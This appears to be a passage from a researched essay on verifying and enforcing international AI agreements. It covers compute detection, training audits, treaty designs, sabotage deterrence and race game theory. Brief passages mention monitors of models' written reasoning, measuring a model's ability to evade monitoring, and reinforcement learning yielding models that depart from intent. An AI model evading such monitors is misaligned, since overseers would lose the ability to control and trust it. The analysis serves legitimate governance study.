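They also have a lower limit on the size of data centre they can detect. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed those below. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, which need large, distinctive cooling plants. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. The limit rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide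 a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the 29,000 in the sum above fall within that range.

An image doesn't show what a data centre is doing. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site at the end of 2025 could have trained more than 20 models the size of GPT-4 in a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The site could also have spent that month answering customers' questions.

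A meter on a data centre's power supply might distinguish training a model from answering customers. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm, while answering customers produces a much less regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows the rhythm even as it drifts. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a training run.

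If inspectors judged each five-minute recording separately, even that rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre, because a day has 288 such periods. They would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data, so the detector still needs a trial at a real data centre. Work on real chips has begun, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200.

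### Inspections and records of workloads

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. IAEA inspectors have done similar work with nuclear material for decades, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Inspections could begin as soon as a government agreed to them. However, inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a forbidden model or doing something harmless, such as translating text.

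Inspectors need records to find out what the chips did. Cloud companies already keep some for billing and maintenance, such as how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. An inspector can use these to estimate the size of a training run. Checking a developer's more detailed account takes further steps, which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out in 2023.

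1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and keeps the data used since the last copy.
2. It gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each copy. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the model but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
3. After the run, the inspectors choose some of the intervals between copies at random.
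4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals and checks that it arrives at the same result.

Suppose a 100-day run has 2,400 hourly intervals and the developer has lied about 5% of them. If the inspectors repeat 60 intervals chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one lie (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using 2.5% of the original compute. The repeated results rarely match the originals exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the inspectors would have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

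This procedure tests what a developer has declared, but it can't reveal a run that the developer left out. To detect such runs, inspectors could record the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recording device that both sides could trust, though the design is only schematic.

An agreement might also limit research, since better methods let developers do more with less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing training runs for forbidden methods and training data for forbidden content. These checks are much less developed. Negotiators would first have to define which improvements are forbidden, and the methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use.

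### Features built into chips

A chip can also provide evidence of what it ran. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data secret from the machine's owner and produces a signed statement of which program ran. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, or that can't connect to enough other chips for a large training run.

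Compliance checks built into chips could be precise and cheap to run, but rivals would have trouble trusting them. Chinese officials would have to believe that an American chip contained no hidden switch, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore see more promise in separate devices attached to the network or power supply. These can be simple enough for both sides to inspect, or to build together in an older chip factory, and a focused effort might produce them within months.

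### Tests by a neutral body

Chip counts and power readings don't show what a model can do or whether its developer tested it properly. A neutral body could run its own tests, but developers don't want to hand over their model weights, and testers don't want to reveal their questions because a developer could then train its model to answer them.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would jointly build, guard and monitor. The developer would send in its encrypted model, and the testers would send in their encrypted tests. The computers would check the model against an earlier commitment to confirm that it was the one in use, and would release only the test results. Nobody seems to have built such a centre. The closest working substitute is joint testing by the network of national AI institutes, which does not include China.

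Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one, because testers can miss an ability. A treaty could require developers to run certain tests, and a neutral body could confirm that they had, but it could not certify that a model was safe.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project know things that instruments can't detect, such as why their employer wanted the model. Governments could give inspectors the right to interview staff in private, and protect employees who report a violation. These arrangements need no new technology, and Harack and colleagues expect governments could set them up comparatively quickly.

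Testimony from employees may not be enough on its own to reveal violations, because employees may be loyal, frightened or mistaken, and a small project has fewer people who might talk. Even the huge Soviet germ weapons programme had been expanding for about sixteen years before a defector described its scale to the West. Testimony is more useful for helping inspectors decide where to look.

### Coe and Vaynman's dilemma

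All these methods reveal information that a rival may be able to use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states keep paying for arms races when limits would leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. States refuse such access because an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show it where their army is weak.

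Coe and Vaynman put this into a mathematical model in which one state might arm in secret and another watches it. If there are no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k*

The left side is what the first state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

- *S* is the value that the deal creates for the two states to share.
- *λ* is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, which then becomes obvious to everyone.
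- *τ* is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded.
- *G* is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught.
- *k* is the cost of the secret work.
- *δ*, slightly less than 1, is the weight that states give to the next period.

With the invented values *S* = 10, *G* = 50, *k* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, and *δ* close enough to 1 to ignore the difference, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9*τ*, so the deal needs at least a one-in-three chance of detection. If satellites and spies provide only a one-in-ten chance of detection, the deal needs inspectors. Inspectors raise *τ*, but what they learn also improves their own country's prospects in a conflict. If the improvement is large enough, that country would do better to break the deal and exploit its advantage. In some cases, no level of inspector access satisfies both sides.

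Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing to hide, because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use their findings to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain refused the inspections France demanded, and the most successful agreement limited only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons each side could monitor by itself.

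These cases matter because, by Coe and Vaynman's estimate, they account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics, which in the theory are partly a result of the dilemma. The dilemma is not always severe, since members of the Chemical Weapons Convention let inspectors into their factories every year. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that new technology can improve both monitoring and espionage, so better sensors will not necessarily make agreement easier.

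The dilemma looks severe for frontier AI. An inspector who studied training records might learn the methods that put one company ahead. If a rival obtained these methods, it could build a more capable model with the same chips, and the inspections would have helped spread the danger they were supposed to limit. Armies that use the same data centres would also have secrets to protect.

### Technical replies

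Engineers can try to build instruments that give inspectors only the information they need to check compliance. A power meter that reports only whether a large training run is under way reveals little about the model. Cryptographic commitments and a neutral data centre would go further by letting inspectors learn whether a run followed the rules, and nothing else, without seeing the data. Governments could also keep AI data centres away from military sites so that inspections would expose less.

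With such tools, Harack and colleagues think that the prospects for verification could change considerably within five years.

| Type of agreement | Possible to verify in 2025 | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
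| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They reached this view on pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. But it depends on a serious effort by governments, and by late 2026 most of the tools for checking computation were still designs, simulations or laboratory measurements. There is also more to monitor each year, because the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

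The neutral data centre would briefly hold the most valuable models of several rivals, which would make it an exceptional target for spies. Each party would also have to trust that no other had tampered with the building, the chips or the software. If the automatic verdict was unclear, people would have to look at the secrets after all.

No single method is reliable enough, so an agreement would have to combine several. A register could show how many chips a country has, satellites could look for undeclared sites, and meters and records could check the declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, cautions that researchers know little about how to combine methods so that each covers the others' weak points without creating new ones.

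A strict rule can be easier to verify than a moderate one. If an agreement permits some kinds of training, inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing. If it requires the chips to be off, inspectors only have to check that the building draws almost no power, which reveals no secrets about the models. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat a complete shutdown as the last resort for any declared data centre that inspectors can't otherwise verify. A shutdown would cost the owner more than any other option, however, and would do nothing about sites that inspectors hadn't found.

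## Proposed international institutions and treaties for AI

Someone would have to act on the evidence from chip registers, power meters and inspectors. Most proposals give that work to a new international body, which would inspect AI developers, limit their largest training runs, ban such runs or build the most advanced AI itself. The institution that 22 leaders asked UN members to explore in September 2026 could do any of these. Another proposal relies on the threat of sabotage instead of an institution.

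### Inspecting: an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies released their models. They wanted it to focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what a chatbot may say to national governments. They did not say where the threshold should be or what would happen to a country that kept inspectors out.

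Belfield supplied many of the missing details in 2024. In his design, as in civil aviation, an international agency checks the national regulators, who check the companies.

1. **National regulators.** A company tells its government before it starts a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Later it also has to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it may need approval.
2. **An International AI Agency.** The agency sets standards for the regulators and monitors whether they meet them. It grows out of the existing network of national AI institutes, starting with tests of frontier models and moving on to trial inspections of data centres.
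3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** This is the counterpart of the NPT. A country may import the most advanced chips only if the agency has certified its regulation.

The chip agreement provides the penalty that OpenAI's proposal lacked. A government that turned inspectors away would lose its supply of new chips, and governments could threaten domestic companies with the same loss. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, but each step would be useful even without the next one.

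Losing access to advanced chips would hardly affect the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States and its allies control the supply, so Washington would have to agree to penalize itself. China already cannot buy the best American chips and is making its own. A defender of the plan could answer that chips could be offered to China in return for accepting inspectors, much as the NPT offers nuclear technology. But the American government would have to be willing to sell its main rival the chips it now withholds.

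### Limiting: the conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which training runs above a compute threshold would remain legal only if they passed an audit. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

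Before making their own proposal, Scholefield and colleagues compared the thresholds in earlier ones. These included proposals by Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, with Akash Wasil; the researcher Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI. The last column below shows how many Nvidia H100 chips a developer would need to reach each threshold, on the same assumptions as in the previous section.

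| Regulation starts at | Proposed by | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | 1, for 29 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bilge | 29, for 100 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Trager and colleagues | 290, for 100 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI | 2,900, for 100 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Belfield | 29,000, for 100 days |

Someone with a single chip could break the strictest of these rules in a month, so inspectors would have to watch university laboratories as well as giant data centres. But a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may already be too high. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had used less than that to train most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders had assumed much more, and their estimates of other companies' training runs may also be too high. Caputo (2025)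 had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that training thresholds overlook gains from longer reasoning.

The usual answer is to revise the threshold often. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to update it, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend a review every couple of months. A treaty could not keep up if each change needed ratification, so its members would have to let a majority bind the rest, as the Montreal Protocol does for chemicals already on its list. The United States and China would then give up a veto over changes that affect their own industries.

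Someone must also decide when a risk is "unacceptable". The researcher Luca Righetti notes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, it may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. He wants tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners can do the laboratory work with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe. Hardly any developer could do so with present methods, so this rule would turn a conditional treaty into something close to a ban.

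### Limits on capability: OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

Compute measures what goes into a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested limiting what comes out. Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wanted developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

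*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N*

where *p₁* is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, and so on for all *N* tokens. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki expects models to gain new transformative abilities when OpenAI's figure reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

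Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave keeping people in charge as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting it. The limits would apply to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

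Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely share. But he objected to basing a limit on loss because it measures only the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, and its abilities can grow a great deal while the loss stays the same. He used scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests to show this with OpenAI's own models, as Faisal reported.

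| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Kaplan had two further objections, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A company could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of the recent incidents.

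Figures from different companies are not comparable either, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a sentence equally well, and the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to −9 for each. If one company splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone without predicting the sentence any better. Developers could avoid this by measuring loss per letter on a shared text.

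Even an imperfect limit might slow progress. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would not stop models from eventually reaching any given level of ability.

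Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. This system would be harder to cheat than a single number but harder to turn into a treaty, since governments would have to agree on how to run each test and combine the results. Neither company has explained how China could check an American company's figures, or the reverse.

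Kaplan's measures could support a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to require by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed its next large training run by six weeks. Eli Lifland (2026) modelled all three steps for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He estimated that the legal waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept it up, and the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These forecasts are uncertain, but they suggest that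 the steps a company can realistically take alone would cause only short delays.

### Prohibiting: bans on superintelligence

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need monitoring. The coalition would also ban some research, including work that brings superintelligence closer. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a site that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing models. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force, even against countries outside the agreement.

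ControlAI also wants a ban on superintelligence, and it lobbies legislators for one. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would limit compute and also ban particular abilities and methods, such as the ability to break out of a system's environment and the use of AI to improve other AI. An international agency would administer the rules, and a tribunal would settle disputes. A ban on an ability doesn't become outdated when training gets more efficient, but inspectors may not discover the ability until the model exists.

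Maria Ressa launched the broadest appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI behaviors and uses. Their examples included putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. They wanted strong enforcement but left its form to governments. People who disagree about superintelligence can still support such a list. As of December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such prohibitions.

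Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that people would lose great benefits, for example in medicine. He also believes that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he would stop if he came to think otherwise.

Lifland disagrees mainly about how long safety will take. He thinks learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home cannot be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. He names MIRI's draft as one model. He would have the United States resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

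This answers Amodei's worry about authoritarian states better than his worry about lost benefits. If companies are only a year or two from making advanced AI safe, a long ban would deprive many people of cures and income for little gain in safety, but a 90-day waiting period is far too short if they are decades away. Nobody can settle yet how long it will take, and which treaty a government finds reasonable depends largely on its estimate.

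### Building jointly: a CERN for AI

Another group of proposals would replace competing projects with a shared one. The usual model is CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European countries have pooled money for particle physics since 1954. Many versions of a "CERN for AI" would fund research by giving European scientists more computing power. They would not forbid anything, so they need no enforcement and do little to slow a race to develop AI.

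In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. It would work in a highly secure facility, and its members would share the benefits. In a related plan, Miotti and Wasil would require everyone else to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same inspectors and penalties as a ban. Bilge would also limit his joint laboratory itself to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

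Like the Baruch Plan, MAGIC would prohibit any national project above the threshold. It would also concentrate great power in one joint laboratory, which could itself lose control of what it built. Supporters reply that one carefully supervised project is safer than several racing each other, and that member states could vote to slow it down. To join, however, the leading countries would have to hand their most valuable technology to a body they did not control.

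Under Belfield's proposal, the United States would keep the lead in a joint project with allies and private companies. He expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of H100 chips and five gigawatts of power, which would be too expensive for almost any single company. Agreements with adversaries would come last, so China might at first see the project as an attempt to win the AI race.

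A 2025 blueprint from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that countries other than the two leaders pool their money, chips and researchers to develop their own advanced AI. This risks adding another competitor to the race, but countries with their own models could refuse unsafe ones from abroad and bargain over the rules. These abilities seemed more valuable after the American access order of June 2026. Members could leave, and the plan would place no new limits on other developers.

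### Deterrence by sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, rivals would deter each other by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that any great power would act to stop a rival from gaining lasting dominance through AI. It could spy on the rival's project, then corrupt a training run by cyberattack and, if that failed, attack the power supply or the data centre.

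Governments would use sabotage to stop a rival's bid for dominance, which is hard to recognise. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that nobody could miss. Sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, so governments would be relying on spies' guesses about how close it was. Acting too early might start a war over an ordinary model, and if a government acted too late, it could wreck the building but not the copies of the model stored elsewhere.

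Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could see enough of each other's projects, or set them back for long enough, for the threat to work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned that the strategy could cause escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors had anticipated some of these objections. They wanted governments to tell each other which projects would provoke a response and what it would be, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

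Those remedies would require governments to agree on which projects are intolerable and to let each other check, which is most of what a treaty would involve and much of what deterrence was meant to avoid. The proposal is more convincing as an account of what might happen without a treaty, or as a last resort for enforcing a ban like MIRI's, than as a way to keep the peace by itself.

### One unannounced training run

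Suppose a company in a member state starts a 100-day training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 87,000 H100s without telling anyone. Its data centre is on the register, but the company has declared that the chips are used to answer customers' questions. The run uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP under both an inspecting agency like Belfield's and a limiting treaty, and 10²⁴ FLOP under a prohibition like MIRI's. The power meters work under all three designs.

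| | Inspecting | Limiting | Prohibiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The meters show training. The national regulator asks the company to explain. | The meters show training. Auditors ask for its planned size. | The run passes the limit within eight hours. Inspectors demand that the chips go off. |
| Day 30 | The company blames several small projects. The agency is negotiating a visit. | The institutes order a pause until they have audited the company. | The chips have been off for weeks, or the government is protecting the company and other members are discussing sanctions. |
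| Day 100 | The agency withdraws the country's certificate and exporters stop selling it chips. The model is finished. | Auditors are examining a model that is 30% trained, or the government has ignored the order and the model is finished. | There is no model, or there is an open conflict between governments. |

The inspecting design can detect the training run but cannot stop it. Nobody outside the country can order the company to stop, and an export ban doesn't affect the 87,000 chips it already has. For the first month, the company can also plausibly claim that it meant to stop in time, because by day 30 it has used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still under the threshold. The rule therefore has to cover the planned size of a run, and the best evidence of a plan comes from the company's documents or employees.

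Under the limiting design, outsiders can order a training run stopped early, but only the company's own government can enforce the order. A government that saw the model as a national asset might let the deadline pass without acting. If it did enforce the pause, the auditors would have to judge an unfinished model with tests that could miss a dangerous ability. The company would keep a saved copy and could resume training within hours of a favourable decision.

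The prohibiting design works fastest, because 87,000 chips training together for a day would have no innocent explanation. It is weaker against hidden runs, because a developer could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days with about 290 H100s, which draw less than half a megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect. The temptation to cheat would also be greater than under the other designs, since a cheat would be improving its models while everyone else had stopped. If the American or Chinese government was behind the run, the other members would have to decide whether to sabotage or bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

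## Whether governments acting together can reduce existential risk

Few governments would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country to enforce a treaty, but they can do a lot without going that far. Joint action against a risk comes in four degrees.

1. **Recognise.** Governments state together that the risk exists.
2. **Coordinate.** They share warnings, tests or research, and each stays free to act as it likes.
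3. **Bind.** They accept legal duties towards each other.
4. **Enforce.** They make a government that breaks its duties pay for it.

At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments recognised the risk of losing control of AI. They have begun to coordinate through the network of AI institutes and through the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open. No treaty yet obliges a state to prevent a loss of control.

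Sceptics doubt that governments will get much further. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage that *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes in order to dispute it. The sceptical case makes four claims:

1. A state in a race gains by carrying on, whatever its rival does.
2. Treaties take longer than AI progress allows.
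3. The leading states refuse to be bound.
4. Treaties rarely change what states do.

Any of the first three could sink a treaty on its own, and the fourth would make even a successful negotiation pointless.

### One race, two games

Suppose that the United States and China must each choose between racing and restraint. The payoffs below are invented, with the American one first.

| | China restrains | China races |
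|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma and presents international law as the solution. Suppose that if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

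These payoffs leave out the possibility that racing ends in disaster for both. Suppose both governments believe that if either races, there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI, and that this would reduce each government's payoff by 30. Each government's expected payoff is then 3 lower in every outcome except mutual restraint.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
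| **US races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If China races, the United States still does better by racing. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to analyse arms races, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

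With these numbers, the governments' incentives change when the expected loss passes 2, which corresponds to about a 7% chance of catastrophe. A government that puts the chance at 5% will race whatever its rival does, while one that puts it at 10% will hold back if its rival does. Recognising a risk is the weakest degree of joint action, but a sincere shared belief in that risk changes the incentives. Signing a declaration is poor evidence of such a belief, since both powers signed the Bletchley Declaration and went on racing.

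Several analysts think the stag hunt is the better description. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives each state its highest payoff when neither races, higher than when it races alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. A state would race to superintelligence because it expected a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat any army would be the worst possible system to lose control of, and a nuclear-armed rival might attack to prevent its completion.

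A government might race to build superintelligence even if it fears disaster. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build superintelligence. By the same reasoning, it would stop if an agreement with inspections cut the 20% to 5%.

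Verification does different work in the two games. In the stag hunt it reassures. If *L* is the expected loss from a race, then with the payoffs above a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival is doing so is greater than

*1 ÷ (L − 1)*

If the expected loss is 3, a state needs to be more than 50% sure of its rival's restraint, but if the loss is 6, it needs to be only more than 20% sure. The more both sides fear the catastrophe, the less reliable inspections have to be, as Katzke and Futerman also conclude. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gains even more by cheating. Inspections have to detect cheating early enough for the rival to start racing too, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 5 to 1. A state no longer gains by cheating when the chance of such early detection is above one half.

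Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. What matters is how the cost of losing control compares with the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

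- If losing control costs less than about 1.6 times the prize, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

A smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

In this model, the leading state is more willing to pause than the trailing state, which may hope to overtake it. The opposite has been true of the United States and China, at least in public. The model treats losing control as equally harmful to both states, so it cannot capture a difference in how much each fears it.

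*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of AI development at any time while safety research advances steadily. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either can be stable. The paper also finds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a company that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model assumes that companies maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

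The sceptic is therefore right about governments that consider the risk small, and President Trump has repeatedly dismissed it. But the incentive to race depends on what governments believe about the risk, and evidence or an accident could change their beliefs. In the RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Governments cannot use any of these models to determine how large the risk is.

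### How long treaties take

Treaties usually come decades after the danger becomes known. The table shows the number of years from an early official or scientific warning, or from the first partial rule, until a more comprehensive treaty entered into force.

| Danger | Starting point | Treaty in force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Fallout from an American test sickens Japanese fishermen, 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 9 |
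| Ozone loss | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 | 15 |
| Theft of nuclear material | IAEA recommendations, 1972 | Physical protection convention, 1987 | 15 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Acheson-Lilienthal report, 1946 | NPT, 1970 | 24 |
| Climate change | US National Academy of Sciences report, 1979 | Kyoto Protocol, 2005 | 26 |
| Nuclear accidents | IAEA plan for emergency help, 1959 | Early notification convention, 1986 | 27 |
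| Tobacco | US Surgeon General's report, 1964 | WHO tobacco convention, 2005 | 41 |
| Biological weapons | Ban on use, 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | 50 |
| Chemical weapons | Ban on use, 1925 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 72 |

The dates for nuclear theft and accidents come from Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. Other starting points would also be reasonable. The list probably makes treaties look quicker than they are, because it leaves out dangers that never led to one.

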